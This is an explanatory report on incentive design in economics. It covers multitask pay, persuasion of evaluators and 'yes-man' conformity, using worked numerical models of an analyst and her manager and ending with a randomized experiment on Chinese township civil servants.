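The case for a flat wage is strongest when the agent cares only about her total effort, however it is divided between tasks. Holmström and Milgrom describe a builder renovating a house. The owner can measure whether he finishes on time, but not whether he is careful and gives good advice, and without some care the job is worthless. The builder willingly works up to a certain number of hours and needs extra pay only to go beyond it. If the owner offers any bonus for punctuality, the builder puts every hour into punctuality, since an hour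 of care is just as tiring and earns nothing. On a flat wage he doesn't mind how he divides his time, so he can follow the owner's wishes. This holds even if the builder is indifferent to risk, so the result doesn't depend on measurement noise. Holmström and Milgrom use it to explain why bonuses for timely completion are common in commercial construction, where buyers can specify and check quality, and surprisingly rare in home renovation.

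Other evidence comes from restaurant chains such as McDonald's. Their franchisees paid royalties of at most 10 per cent of sales and kept the rest, while managers of company-owned restaurants typically had no explicit incentive. Holmström and Milgrom attribute the difference to the restaurant's value as an asset, which is hard to measure. A franchisee owns that value and will look after it even when sales earn her a lot, whereas a manager on a steep commission might let it run down. They also cite studies of electronics firms in which the difficulty of measuring individual sales was the best predictor of whether a firm employed its own salespeople instead of using independent agents. These patterns fit the model well, but here too the firms chose the arrangements themselves. In a survey of the literature, Prendergast (1999) predicts more generally that complex jobs will seldom have explicit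 performance pay because they offer many ways to shift effort.

Two recent papers suggest addressing this problem through hiring. In *Misaligned Agents* (2026), Chaigneau and Sahuguet find that firms do best to hire managers who themselves favour whatever the firm measures badly. *The Value of Non-Value-Maximizing Managers* (Chaigneau, Edmans and Sahuguet, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion for companies that pursue social impact alongside profit. For the school, this means hiring teachers who love teaching pupils to reason, because a reward for test scores is less likely to distract them.

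The company can also limit activities that compete with the work it wants, without changing pay. Holmström and Milgrom argue that an employer should restrict private business during office hours most tightly for workers whose performance is hard to measure. An official on a fixed wage lacks the reason to return to work that commission gives a salesperson. Holmström and Milgrom also suggest dividing jobs so that one worker gets the tasks that are easy to measure, with strong incentives, and another gets the rest, with weak ones.

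### Persuasion as a second task

Unlike reasoning skills, which are valuable but unmeasured, persuasion raises measured performance without benefiting the company. Holmström and Milgrom allow for such behavior. They mention the manipulation of accounting figures and cite a teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, who in 1989 gave her geography pupils test answers to improve her own performance rating. They don't work out how effort divides between output and persuasion. The examples below were worked out for this report by applying their standard model with simple numbers, and do not appear in their article.

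Let a1 be the analyst's effort at running the shops well and a2 her effort at making them look well run, for instance by having staff rearrange the displays before each of the manager's visits. The two efforts together cost her

(a1² + a2²)/2 + δ·a1·a2,

where δ measures how far they compete. If δ is zero, an hour of one leaves the cost of the other unchanged. The manager's grade reflects a1 + γ·a2, with γ his susceptibility, and the company pays b per unit of grade. It also pays v per unit of a1 that the auditors verify. One more unit of productive effort therefore earns her b + v, and one more unit of persuasion earns γ·b. She sets each equal to its marginal cost:

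b + v = a1 + δ·a2
γ·b = a2 + δ·a1.

Solving the pair gives

a1 = [b + v − δ·γ·b] / (1 − δ²)
a2 = [γ·b − δ·(b + v)] / (1 − δ²),

as long as neither comes out negative. The table sets b and γ to 1 and raises the pay for verified work.

| Verified pay, v | Productive effort, δ = 0.5 | Persuasion, δ = 0.5 | Productive effort, δ = 0 | Persuasion, δ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 1 | 1 |
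| 0.5 | 4/3 | 1/3 | 1.5 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 |

Adding verified pay reduces persuasion only if the two kinds of effort draw on the same time or energy. If they do, then at v = 1 she puts 2 units into running the shops and none into persuasion, because she is already so stretched that the disutility of even the first unit of persuasion would be 1, the same as what it would earn. If they don't, verified pay makes her work harder at running the shops and leaves persuasion unchanged.

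Rearranging displays before a visit probably competes with running the shops, because the staff could be serving customers instead. Other persuasion takes almost no time from other work. Someone who runs shops can call a poor month a "transition period" just as quickly as a poor month, and tying her pay to verified results will not stop her. Persuasion and productive effort can even support each other, so that δ is negative. If she studies her customers closely, she will run better shops and also know which figures will impress her manager. With δ = −0.5, persuasion rises from 2 to 8/3 as v rises from 0 to 1.

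For δ above zero, persuasion stops once

v ≥ b·(γ/δ − 1).

With δ at 0.5 and b at 1, the company needs v to be at least 1 to crowd out persuasion when γ is 1, and at least 3 when γ is 2. Crowding out persuasion is therefore much more expensive when the manager is easily impressed. Cutting b lowers the threshold and also reduces persuasion directly. Suppose the company shifts half the analyst's bonus from the grade to verified sales, so that b and v are both 0.5, with γ at 1. Even with δ at zero, the lower b alone halves her persuasion, from 1 to 0.5, while her productive effort stays at 1.

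Once she has begun persuading, a higher rate of pay for the grade leads to more persuasion but not necessarily more work. Take γ = 3, δ = 0.5 and v = 1. With no pay for the grade, she puts 1 unit of effort into running the shops. As the rate b rises to 0.2, this grows to 1.2, and she does no persuading because it isn't yet worth the effort. Above 0.2 she begins to persuade, and persuasion crowds out work. At b = 1 her persuasion has reached 8/3 and her productive effort has fallen to 2/3, so the company is paying more for less work even though her grade has kept rising.

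### When total effort is fixed

In these examples the analyst can work harder overall when pay improves, but some people are already working as hard as they can. Suppose her capacity is fixed, so that the cost expression above always equals a constant, K. She then chooses the combination of efforts that pays the most within that capacity. The proportions are the same as before, since they depend only on how b + v compares with γ·b, but the amounts now depend on K.

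With b = γ = 1 and δ = v = 0.5, she puts four units of effort into running the shops for every unit of persuasion. If the company doubles both b and v, she still divides her effort four to one, and because her total effort is fixed, neither amount changes. In the earlier version, the same doubling would have doubled both efforts, raising persuasion from 1/3 to 2/3 while its share of the total stayed at one fifth. The textbook chapter *Multi-tasking* calls this property "incentives scale". It holds for cost functions like this one, in which doubling all the rates doubles all the efforts. Stronger incentives can thus increase the hours spent on persuasion without increasing its share of effort, or, when capacity is fixed, leave both unchanged.

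When capacity is fixed, verified pay reduces persuasion even when δ is zero, meaning that neither effort makes the other more tiring. With K = b = γ = 1 and no verified pay, she puts 1 unit into each activity. Raising v to 1 cuts persuasion to 0.63 and raises productive effort to 1.26, because she can put more effort into the shops only by giving up some persuasion.

The switch is more abrupt if she has a fixed number of hours and each hour counts the same no matter how many came before. She then spends every hour on whichever activity pays better. With b = 1 and γ = 2, she spends all her hours on persuasion when v is below 1 and none when v is above 1. As with the builder choosing between care and punctuality, a small change in pay can move her from one extreme to the other.

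### When the company chooses the rate

So far the analyst has responded to rates that the company set for no stated reason. Now let the company choose b, with no verified measure and no competition between the efforts, so that v and δ are both zero. She puts b units into the shops and γ·b into persuasion. If a unit of productive effort is worth 1 to the company and the grade has an error variance of σ², the surplus is

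b − b²/2 − γ²·b²/2 − r·σ²·b²/2.

The three deductions are the cost of her work, the cost of her persuasion and the risk premium. The company pays for her persuasion even though it gains nothing from it, because the salary has to make the whole job acceptable to her. The surplus is largest when

b = 1 / (1 + γ² + r·σ²),

and her persuasion is then

a2 = γ / (1 + γ² + r·σ²).

As the manager's susceptibility γ rises, each unit of persuasion moves the grade further, but the company responds by paying less for the grade. The first effect is larger until γ² reaches 1 + r·σ², so persuasion increases up to that point and declines beyond it.

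| Susceptibility, γ | Rate b, no noise | Persuasion, no noise | Rate b, r·σ² = 3 | Persuasion, r·σ² = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.24 | 0.12 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.13 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.06 | 0.24 | 0.05 | 0.20 |

The noiseless columns explain the retail example at the start of the analysis, where persuasion rose from 8 hours to a peak of 10 and then fell back to 8 as γ fell from 2 to 1 to 0.5. With more noise, the peak is lower and occurs at a higher γ. A company with very little persuasion may therefore have a manager whom nobody can sway, or one so easily swayed that his grades hardly affect anyone's pay. The surplus distinguishes the two cases because it equals half of b at the best rate and so falls steadily as γ rises.

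Noise in the grade affects persuasion, as it does productive effort, only if the company resets b. If the company does so and γ = 1, removing the noise raises persuasion from 0.2 to 0.5. A sharper impression also led to more persuasion in the influence-cost model, but there it was because the manager gave the impression more weight in his decision.

Evidence from real firms gives only weak support to the idea that noise lowers incentive pay. According to *The Tenuous Trade-Off between Risk and Incentives* (2002), studies have had little success in showing that incentive pay is lower in more uncertain settings. The paper suggests that firms in uncertain settings leave more decisions to their workers, then pay by results so that workers make those decisions in the firm's interest. If so, noise and strong incentives can occur together, and the claim that persuasion falls as noise rises holds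 only if the worker's responsibilities stay the same.

### Distortion and noise

George Baker's models show why susceptibility and noise should be kept apart. In *Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (2002), Baker describes a performance measure by two numbers, its distortion and its risk, and argues that the trade-off between them explains many puzzles in incentive design. A noisy measure varies randomly around the result the company wants, while a distorted one rewards the agent for pursuing something else. A salesperson on a revenue commission, for example, will chase a sale that makes no profit as eagerly as a profitable one.

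Baker had already shown in a 1992 model that distortion alone can justify weak incentives. As Holmström and Milgrom describe it, the agent knows more than the employer about the circumstances of each decision, and an imperfect measure leads him to put effort into the wrong ones. This result doesn't require anyone to dislike risk. The rule for b gives the same answer, because when r is zero the best rate is 1/(1 + γ²), which is below 1 for any manager who can be swayed.

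Budde traces the study of this problem in linear models to Feltham and Xie (1994), who called it a lack of *congruity* between the measure, here the grade, and the company's benefit. Each can be drawn as an arrow whose coordinates are its weights on productive effort and persuasion. The benefit's arrow is (1, 0) and the grade's is (1, γ). The squared cosine of the angle between them, 1/(1 + γ²), measures congruity, and it equals 1 when the arrows point the same way. Congruity falls to one half when γ = 1, which puts the arrows 45 degrees apart, and to one fifth when γ = 2.

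Without noise, congruity is also the share of the best possible surplus that the company can reach with this grade. In the retail example, a grade that nobody could sway would have produced a surplus of €400. The actual grade, with a γ of 2, produced €80, one fifth of that.

Averaging grades reduces noise but not distortion. Suppose a second manager also visits the shops and grades the analyst independently, and the same displays impress both managers. Averaging their grades halves the error variance and leaves γ unchanged. With γ = 2 and r·σ² falling from 3 to 1.5, the company raises b from 0.125 to 0.154, and persuasion rises from 0.25 to 0.31. The company is still better off, because the stronger incentive also leads the analyst to work more.

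Weak incentives in a pay contract are poor evidence of how much persuasion is going on, because they could be a response to either noise or manipulation. Holmström and Milgrom remark in a footnote that if an agent can manipulate the measure, and wastes resources in doing so, the best incentives can be exactly the same as in the model with noise. The formula for b shows how, since γ² and r·σ² enter it in the same way. The best rate is 0.25 if the grade has no noise and γ² is 3, and it is also 0.25 if nobody can sway the grade and r·σ² is 3. The analyst puts 0.43 units of effort into persuasion in the first case and none in the second.

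### A supervision signal that the agent can manipulate

In Corgnet and Rodriguez-Lara's *Are you a good employee or simply a good guy?* (2013), a worker's contract uses both a hard signal, her output, and a signal from supervision that she can manipulate. Manipulating it takes her away from productive work. They find that the possibility of manipulation weakens incentives and makes it more costly for the employer to get the efficient level of work. In the 2012 version, when the worker alone bears the cost of her influence, the result is wage compression, a smaller difference in pay between good and bad evaluations.

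The result can reverse when manipulation damages output enough. The employer may then prefer a contract with strong incentives that deters manipulation altogether. In the 2012 version, employers also tolerate influence from less productive workers but deter it in more productive ones, whose lost working time reduces output more.

The linear model produces a similar pattern. Suppose the company can pay the analyst on both the grade and verified sales, and that sales depend more on luck, so that r·σ² is 3 for sales and 1 for the grade. Let γ be 2. If persuasion takes nothing from her work (δ = 0), the company does best to pay 0.13 on the grade and 0.22 on sales and accept 0.26 units of persuasion. To eliminate persuasion, it would have to stop paying on the grade, which is the less noisy measure. If the efforts compete (δ = 0.5), the company can deter persuasion while still paying on the grade.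 The best rates are then 0.09 on the grade and 0.27 on sales. This three-to-one ratio is just enough to stop her persuading, and her productive effort rises slightly, from 0.35 to 0.36.

Corgnet and Rodriguez-Lara also show that the employer may do best not to supervise, even if supervision costs next to nothing. This doesn't hold in the linear model if the company can set each rate freely. A very small rate on the grade encourages some extra work, while the losses from risk and persuasion grow only with the square of the rate, so a small enough rate always helps. But companies often can't adjust pay so finely. Suppose the company has to pay the same rate on the grade and on sales, δ is zero and the manager is more easily swayed, with γ at 4. The company's best surplus is 0.083 with the grade and 0.125 without it, so it should pay on sales alone and stop grading her.

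## Why employees report what the supervisor already believes

The company is now considering a second country, and the manager asks the analyst how many shops that market could support in five years. She will get her bonus long before anyone knows the answer. The manager formed his own opinion during a short visit. In the earlier examples, the analyst tried to influence a signal that the manager used to judge her. Here she can earn a good evaluation by working out what he already thinks and reporting something close to it.

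Prendergast (1993), in *A Theory of "Yes Men"*, traces this behaviour to the firm's need to motivate its workers when it can assess them only through a supervisor's judgment. The behaviour can arise even if the supervisor isn't vain and doesn't enjoy flattery.

### Paying for closeness to an opinion

The Overcoming Bias blog post *Why Yes Men* explains the paper's mechanism. A boss wants to know a number X, here the number of shops. An employee can study the question and reach a finding S, which is more accurate the harder she works. The boss has a rougher estimate, M. If nobody will learn anything more about X, the boss can reward the employee only for how close the estimate she reports is to his.

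Such pay does reward effort. Suppose the analyst's finding and the manager's opinion each have a typical error of 3 shops, and the company deducts €10 from her pay for each unit of squared distance between them. If the errors are unrelated, the squared distance averages 9 + 9 = 18, so she loses €180 on average. If she works harder and halves her error, the average distance falls to 11.25 and her loss to €112.50. Although the manager's opinion is a poor guide to the market, an analyst who knows the market well will still tend to land nearer to that opinion than one who doesn't.

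The trouble starts when she learns something about M itself, the number the manager has in mind. Over lunch he remarks that the rival chains in that market looked busy, which gives her a hint, Z, of M. A report near Z will probably be near M too, whatever the market is like. The company wanted to pay her for studying the market, but it now also pays her for picking up hints about the manager's opinion.

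### How much weight the hint gets

Even an honest analyst would give the hint some weight, because he learned something from the manager's visit. Kim and Ryu point out in *Yes-Men and No-Men* that a person who receives an instruction can't ignore the information in it, even when his own evidence points the other way. Conformity is therefore a problem only to the extent that it exceeds what an honest estimate would contain.

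A simple version of the model shows how far beyond it goes. Let

S = X + noise, with precision h_S
M = X + noise, with precision h_M
Z = M + noise, with precision h_Z,

where the errors are independent and normally distributed. Assume also a *diffuse prior*, meaning that neither person had any idea of X before these signals arrived.

To lose as little pay as possible, the analyst reports her best guess of M. The hint tells her about M with precision h_Z. Her own finding also tells her about M, but with two errors in the way, hers and the manager's. Their variances add up to 1/h_S + 1/h_M, which is a precision of h_S·h_M/(h_S + h_M). Each source counts in proportion to its precision, so the rewarded report gives the hint a weight of

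h_Z / [h_Z + h_S·h_M/(h_S + h_M)].

An honest analyst reports her best guess of X instead. Now her finding has precision h_S, and it is the hint that comes with two errors, the manager's and the one in her reading of him. Its precision as a guide to the market is H = h_M·h_Z/(h_M + h_Z), and its weight is

H / (h_S + H).

The difference between the two weights is *excess conformity*, the weight that a report gives to the evaluator's opinion beyond what an honest estimate would give it. Written out, the two fractions have the same denominator, and the difference simplifies to

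1 / (1 + h_M/h_S + h_M/h_Z).

Suppose the analyst's research points to 20 shops, the manager's remarks suggest he is thinking of 26, and all three precisions are equal. The honest weight on the hint is one third and the rewarded weight is two thirds, so she believes the market could support 22 shops but reports 24.

The table changes the manager's accuracy and keeps h_S and h_Z at 1.

| Precision of the manager's opinion, h_M | Weight on the hint, rewarded report | Weight on the hint, honest estimate | Excess conformity |
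|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.83 | 0.17 | 0.67 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| 4 | 0.56 | 0.44 | 0.11 |

Excess conformity falls as the manager becomes more accurate, because guessing his opinion and estimating the market become nearly the same task. If he knew the exact answer, he could pay employees for agreeing with him without causing excess conformity.

A more accurate analyst defers less to the hint overall but holds back more of what she knows. If h_S rises from 1 to 4 while the other precisions stay at 1, the weight on the hint in her report falls from 0.67 to 0.56. But an honest estimate would now give the hint a weight of only 0.11, so excess conformity rises from 0.33 to 0.44. Even an analyst who knew the exact answer would report a number halfway between the truth and the hint, because she is also trying to match the manager's mistakes, which her knowledge of the market doesn't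 help her predict. An analyst who knows nothing about the market shows no excess conformity, since the hint is her best estimate.

### What is left for the manager to learn

The manager can try to discount the report, as he did in the influence-cost model. If he knows that the analyst gave the hint a weight of two thirds, he can subtract two thirds of his own opinion and multiply the rest by three. But he doesn't know exactly what she inferred from lunch, so his correction can introduce an error. Suppose he is thinking of 27 shops and she took the hint to be 26. He receives a report of 24, subtracts 18, and multiplies the remaining 6 by three to get 18 shops. Her research pointed to 20, so her error of one shop about his opinion has become an error of two in his estimate of her findings.

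On average, this correction leaves him with a version of her finding that has a precision of 0.2, compared with 1 for the finding itself. The rewarded report reduces his typical error from 3 shops to 2.7, while the plain finding would have reduced it to 2.1. If the hint is perfect, she reports M and he learns nothing.

This loss is why a firm may give up incentive pay. In the example with equal precisions for M and Z, no bonus can make the employee's report more useful to the manager than a finding of precision 1. Even if the bonus led her to learn the exact truth, her report would lie halfway between the truth and the hint, and after correcting for this as well as he could, the manager would still be left with the hint's error, which has precision 1. If professional pride alone would bring her finding to that precision, the company does better to pay a flat salary and ask her what she found.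 The bonus is worth considering only if she would otherwise learn very little. As in the multitask model, the case for weak incentives depends on people doing some work without being paid extra for it.

Prendergast shows that conformity causes inefficiency even when workers don't mind risk, so the argument for flat pay here doesn't depend on protecting them from it. He also expects firms to centralise decisions more than they otherwise would. The example suggests this is partly because a manager loses little by deciding without a report that mostly repeats his own opinion.

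### Studying the boss

So far the analyst has picked up the hint at lunch, so conforming has taken no effort. But the analyst could also spend time learning more about what the manager believes, by asking the manager's assistant what he said after the visit or by rereading the manager's old memos. That time counts fully as persuasion effort, because the company learns nothing about the market from it.

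In the model it also pays well. The expected squared distance between her report and M is

1 / [h_Z + h_S·h_M/(h_S + h_M)].

Adding a unit of precision to the hint reduces this distance (1 + h_S/h_M)² times as much as adding a unit to her finding. The factor is 4 when the two precisions are equal. With h_S at 1, it is 25 if the manager knows little (h_M = 0.25) and about 1.6 if he knows a lot (h_M = 4). If both kinds of precision take the same effort, an analyst who already knows something about the market will put all her further effort into learning the manager's opinion. She will keep studying the market only if his opinion is much harder to find out.

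Having a hint of the supervisor's opinion also weakens the employee's reason to study the market. When h_S is 1, a hint with a precision of 1 cuts the return on a more accurate finding to one ninth, so the company would need a bonus nine times as large to get the same effort from her. A supervisor who announced his estimate beforehand could not reward effort at all, as Overcoming Bias points out, so he should hide his opinion until the last moment. He could also compare employees' estimates with one another, but they would then have the same reason to learn their colleagues' estimates, and he would have to discourage them from talking.

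Real bosses who surround themselves with yes-men usually make their opinions plain rather than hiding them. Overcoming Bias considers this the main feature that Prendergast's paper misses, and suggests two explanations. The first is that bosses have bosses too. A superior who sees that a manager and his staff disagree may conclude that the manager is incompetent, so the manager makes sure his staff know what to agree with. The second is that the manager wants to show dominance. The post offers no evidence for either, but the first fits the model well because it applies the same reward for agreement one level higher.

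Prendergast and Topel, in *Favoritism in Organizations*, meet a similar difficulty when they ask how a firm can stop supervisors from favouring people they like. They count the creation of "yes men" among the dangers of checking supervisors' decisions directly. They expect firms instead to make pay less sensitive to performance, allocate rewards by bureaucratic procedure and tie wages to jobs, even though such procedures sometimes reward the wrong person.

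### When the bonus gets larger

In this model, a larger deduction for distance from M doesn't change the best report for a given finding and hint, because it multiplies the loss from every possible report by the same number. With a flat salary, the analyst has no reason to report anything other than 22 shops. With any deduction, however small, she reports 24, and she still reports 24 when the deduction is ten times as large.

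That holds as long as her accuracy stays the same. But the company offers the bonus to make her work harder, and if she does, h_S rises. Suppose each unit of precision in her finding lowers her payoff by 1, and each unit of squared distance from M lowers it by b. If h_M and h_Z are both 1 and b is above 1, she chooses h_S = (√b − 1)/2.

| Incentive strength, b | Precision of her finding, h_S | Weight on the hint | Excess conformity | Precision the manager recovers |
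|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| 9 | 1 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.20 |
| 25 | 2 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.36 |
| 81 | 4 | 0.56 | 0.44 | 0.55 |

Whether stronger incentives increase conformity now depends on how it is measured. As the bonus grows, the analyst's reports put less weight on the hint about the manager's opinion, but they are slanted further from what she believes. The manager learns more in each row, because her greater accuracy outweighs the greater slant, but he still learns only a small part of what she knows. Without any hint, a bonus of 9 would have led her to a finding of precision 3, and she would have reported it unchanged.

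### A cost of lying

The sudden jump from honesty to full conformity assumes that misreporting has no downside for the analyst, but many people dislike lying. *A Generalized Principal Agent Model With Lying Costs* (Hafalir and Menzies, 2022) cites a 2019 analysis of data from 90 experiments, which proposed that people tell the truth mainly because they prefer to be honest and to be seen as honest. The second motive is probably weaker here, because only the analyst knows that her honest estimate was 22.

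Suppose she suffers a cost of λ for each unit of squared distance between her report and her honest estimate, in addition to losing b for each unit of squared distance from M. Her best report is then an average of the honest number and the rewarded one, and excess conformity becomes

[b/(b + λ)] · 1/(1 + h_M/h_S + h_M/h_Z).

She reports 22.4 shops if λ is four times b, 23 if the two are equal, and 23.6 if b is four times λ. Her report now rises gradually with incentive strength and levels off as it approaches 24.

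How her report responds to the bonus depends on what sort of lie troubles her. Suppose any lie, large or small, bothers her as much as losing €50. She then lies only if honesty would lower her expected pay by more than that. At €10 per unit of squared distance, reporting her honest estimate of 22 instead of the rewarded 24 costs her €40 on average, so she tells the truth. If the manager's remarks had pointed to 32 shops, her honest estimate would have been 24 and the rewarded report 28. Honesty would have cost her €160, so she would have lied. A larger bonus therefore makes her lie in more cases but doesn't change what she reports when she lies. She lies when her research disagrees most with the manager, which is when he most needs to hear about it.

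Even a very honest analyst may have no reason to work. If her hint about the manager's opinion is as precise as his knowledge of the market, an analyst who knows nothing else about the market honestly reports the hint, and one who knows the exact answer reports that answer. Both miss the manager's opinion by a typical 3 shops, the first because of the error in the hint and the second because of the error in his opinion. Paying for closeness to his opinion rewards an honest analyst's effort only when he knows the market more precisely than she knows his opinion. When the reverse is true, learning more about the market lowers her pay.

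The company can solve this by relying on her honesty in a different way. In Hafalir and Menzies's model, the agent declares how much effort she made and incurs a lying cost if the declaration is false. When that cost is high enough, the firm can reach the *first best*, the result it would get if it could watch the agent work. It can ask the analyst how hard she studied the market and pay her for that effort. The standard contract is the special case in which the lying cost is zero. Hafalir and Menzies think a firm offering this contract also tells the agent it considers her completely untrustworthy.

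### Asking what she found and what she thinks he thinks

Ewerhart and Schmitz (2000), in *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts*, dispute that firms must trade off effort against honesty. They show that a well-designed contract, which they call an *integrity contract*, gets the worker to make the effort and report her information truthfully, so the firm reaches the first best. On their account, the conflict comes from the kind of contract Prendergast considered.

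A contract with this property is easy to construct for the analyst, though theirs may take a different form. The manager asks her for two numbers, what her research found and what she thinks he believes. Her pay depends only on how close the second number comes to M. She still has a reason to study the market, since a better finding helps her predict his opinion, and she has no reason to distort the first number, since it doesn't affect her pay. In the example, she writes down 20 and 24. Because advice and pay now depend on separate numbers, the manager gets her finding at its full precision of 1, instead of the 0.2 he could recover from a single report.

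The contract works only if the manager's opinion stays at least partly hidden, because otherwise the analyst can predict it without doing any research. The manager also has to record his opinion truthfully, but if he pays the bonus out of his own budget, he may be tempted to claim a figure further from the analyst's. When the hint is as good as in the example, the bonus has to be large, which is a problem if the analyst is risk-averse.

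The contract also gives her no reason to tell the truth about her finding. Research that points to 20 shops with a hint of 26, and research that points to 22 with a hint of 25, both lead her to expect that the manager believes in 24. Because her beliefs about his opinion are the same in both cases, no payment that depends only on his opinion and her answers can make her strictly prefer to report 20 in the first and 22 in the second. At best, the contract leaves her indifferent. She will then be honest if she slightly dislikes lying, but a slight worry about her next promotion is enough to move her reported finding towards the manager's view. A firm that uses such a contract therefore has to convince her that nobody will hold her finding against her later.

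### Competing for promotion

*Yes Men in Tournaments* (Nyman and Cummins, 2013) studies promotion. Employees gather private information, use it to make an investment decision, and compete for a prize. They can end up agreeing too much with the supervisor's opinion, even though their pay isn't set by how closely they match it. In a 2007 working paper, Nyman and Cummins find that this happens when the supervisor's prior opinion is strong and little further information arrives.

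An example shows why both conditions matter. Suppose the manager thinks there is a 70 per cent chance that entering the second country is the right decision. Able analysts reach the right conclusion 90 per cent of the time and the others 60 per cent. Half of all analysts are able, but no analyst knows whether she is one of them. One analyst's research indicates that the company should stay out. Given these odds, she puts the chance that her research is right at 56 per cent, so her honest advice is to stay out.

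If the manager assumes that recommendations are honest, someone who favours entry looks 55 per cent likely to be able, and someone who opposes it 42.5 per cent. If he promotes people before the outcome is clear, the employee therefore does best by recommending entry. If he first learns which decision was right, someone who recommended it looks 60 per cent likely to be able, and someone who recommended the other looks 20 per cent likely. She then does best by recommending what she thinks is most likely to be right, which is staying out. Waiting for the outcome restores honest advice here because the company no longer has to judge her recommendation against the manager's opinion. If he had started with no leaning, both recommendations would have made her look equally able, and she would have had no reason to conform.

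Nyman and Cummins find that yes-man behaviour may reduce both the strength of the tournament's incentives and employees' effort to gather information to zero, or push both above the efficient level. The first possibility resembles Prendergast's firm that gives up on incentive pay. The working paper lists a larger pay rise on promotion among the firm's possible responses, so a firm with a serious conformity problem might have either very weak incentives or very strong ones.

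Both versions of the paper also recommend replacing tournaments with individual contracts and comparing employees who face similar uncertainty. The 2007 version adds evaluation by a committee, so that any one supervisor's opinion matters less. In the shop example, the average opinion of four managers with independent errors has a precision of 4 instead of 1. If the analyst's hint about the average is no better than the hint she would get about one manager's opinion, excess conformity falls from 0.33 to 0.11. If she gets an equally good hint from each of the four, it falls to 0.17. As with the second grader in the multitask model, a committee doesn't help if its members share the same mistaken view.

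Ambition can also lead to disagreement. Kim and Ryu consider people who privately know how accurate their information is. Someone with better information has more reason to depart from an instruction, so others may take disobedience as a sign of talent, and a person who wants to seem able may disobey too often. In the shop example, an honest analyst with a precision of 4 would report 20.7 shops, and one with a precision of 1 would report 22. If the manager promotes analysts who seem well informed and doesn't pay for agreement, the less accurate analyst has a reason to report a number below 22, further from the manager's opinion.

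## Where the three models agree, where they conflict, and what studies of people show

A company that wants the analyst to spend less time persuading her manager could have her figures audited, find a better-informed manager, or make less depend on his opinion. The three models' predictions sometimes differ on which of these would work. In the table, a plus means persuasion effort rises with the condition on the left, a minus that it falls, and a zero that it stays the same. In the yes-man column, persuasion means excess conformity.

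| What increases | Influence costs | Multitask pay | Yes-men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verifiability | − because the manager relies less on his impression | − if work and persuasion compete; 0 if they don't; + if they help each other, or if the company responds with a large enough rise in the bonus on the grade | − and down to zero if the true answer arrives before the company settles pay |
| Evaluator precision | + if his impression gets sharper; − if he knows more independently | 0 under fixed pay; + if the company resets the bonus | − if his own opinion gets more accurate and no easier to guess |
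| Incentive strength | + in proportion to the stake | + in hours, but 0 in share if all rates rise together; 0 in both if capacity is fixed | + all at once with the first euro; + gradually if bigger lies trouble her more |

The models agree most closely on verifiability. A hard signal that arrives in time usually reduces persuasion in all three, and the exceptions come from the multitask model. All three also predict that an employee with nothing to gain from the evaluator's opinion won't try to sway it.

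### Two kinds of precision

In the influence-cost model, the analyst puts more effort into persuasion when the evaluator's impression of her is more precise, and less when the evaluator's independent prior knowledge of her is more precise. If the precision of both doubles, the impression keeps the same weight and her effort doesn't change. Her effort therefore depends on the share of the evaluator's information that comes through a channel she can influence.

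This explains most of the disagreement in the middle row of the table. In the multitask model, precision describes the grade, which the analyst can sway. Removing noise from the grade therefore resembles sharpening the impression, except that nobody puts more weight on the grade until the company rewrites the contract. In the yes-man model, precision describes the opinion the manager already holds when he reads the report. More precision reduces persuasion, as independent knowledge does, but for a different reason. The manager still rewards agreement, but agreeing with him is now closer to being right.

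The models still conflict over a manager who is fairly sure of himself. In the influence-cost model, a stronger prior always reduces persuasion. In the promotion example, distortion appears when the manager starts to lean towards one option and disappears when he is sure enough. The analyst had no reason to conform when he had no leaning, but she did when he was 70 per cent sure that entry was right. Once his confidence passes 75 per cent, and assuming it is justified, her honest advice would be to enter, whatever her research found, so conforming no longer distorts it. A well-informed manager is therefore better protected from employees who try to change his mind than from those who tell him what they think he already believes.

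### Gradual, proportional and sudden responses to rewards

The three models' answers about incentive strength come from different assumptions about how burdensome persuasion is. In the influence-cost and simple multitask models, each further hour is more burdensome than the last, so doubling every reward doubles the analyst's persuasion and any productive work that is rewarded, unless she is already at full capacity. In the yes-man model, slanting a report takes no extra time, so she slants it as much for a tiny bonus as for a large one, as long as her research stays equally good.

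A dislike of lying makes each person's response gradual only if large lies trouble her more than small ones. But a workforce's average response can be gradual even if each employee minds all lies equally, because employees may give in at different sums. Suppose those sums are spread evenly between €0 and €100. Each additional €10 at stake then leads another tenth of employees to give in, so the average report moves gradually towards the manager's view, although each individual's report changes all at once. Average conformity therefore can't show whether large lies trouble people more than small ones, and a researcher has to follow individuals to find out.

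Only the multitask model predicts a smooth peak in persuasion as susceptibility, γ, rises, and only if the company resets the bonus each time γ changes. The influence-cost model predicts a sharper pattern when the company can block access to the manager. In the earlier example with L = 0.3 and no hard signal, persuasion climbs to 0.6 as the precision of the impression rises to 1.5, then drops to zero. With the rules held fixed, none of the models predicts that persuasion peaks as incentives strengthen.

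### Civil servants who did not know whose opinion counted

Evidence on these predictions is hard to collect. De Janvry, He and colleagues (2023), in *Subjective Performance Evaluation, Influence Activities, and Bureaucratic Work Behavior*, explain that people hide their attempts to please an evaluator, and that an observer who notices these attempts can't easily tell whether they come from ambition or friendliness. Measuring the damage also requires something that changes the attempts but not the people making them.

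De Janvry and colleagues found such a change in a Chinese programme that hires graduates on two-year contracts as clerks, teachers and nurses in rural townships. Each graduate has two supervisors of equal rank, a party leader and an administrative leader, who both give her work. She normally knows from the start which of them will evaluate her, and that supervisor's opinion largely decides whether she gets a permanent post. With two provincial governments, the researchers ran an experiment on all 3,785 graduates employed there in 2017. For each graduate, they drew one of the two supervisors at random as the evaluator. In September 2017 they told two thirds of the graduates who their evaluator was, and told the rest that the draw would take place at the end of the evaluation period. By the final survey in June 2018, about a quarter of the graduates had dropped out, mostly because they or their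 supervisors had changed posts. Dropout rates were similar under both schemes.

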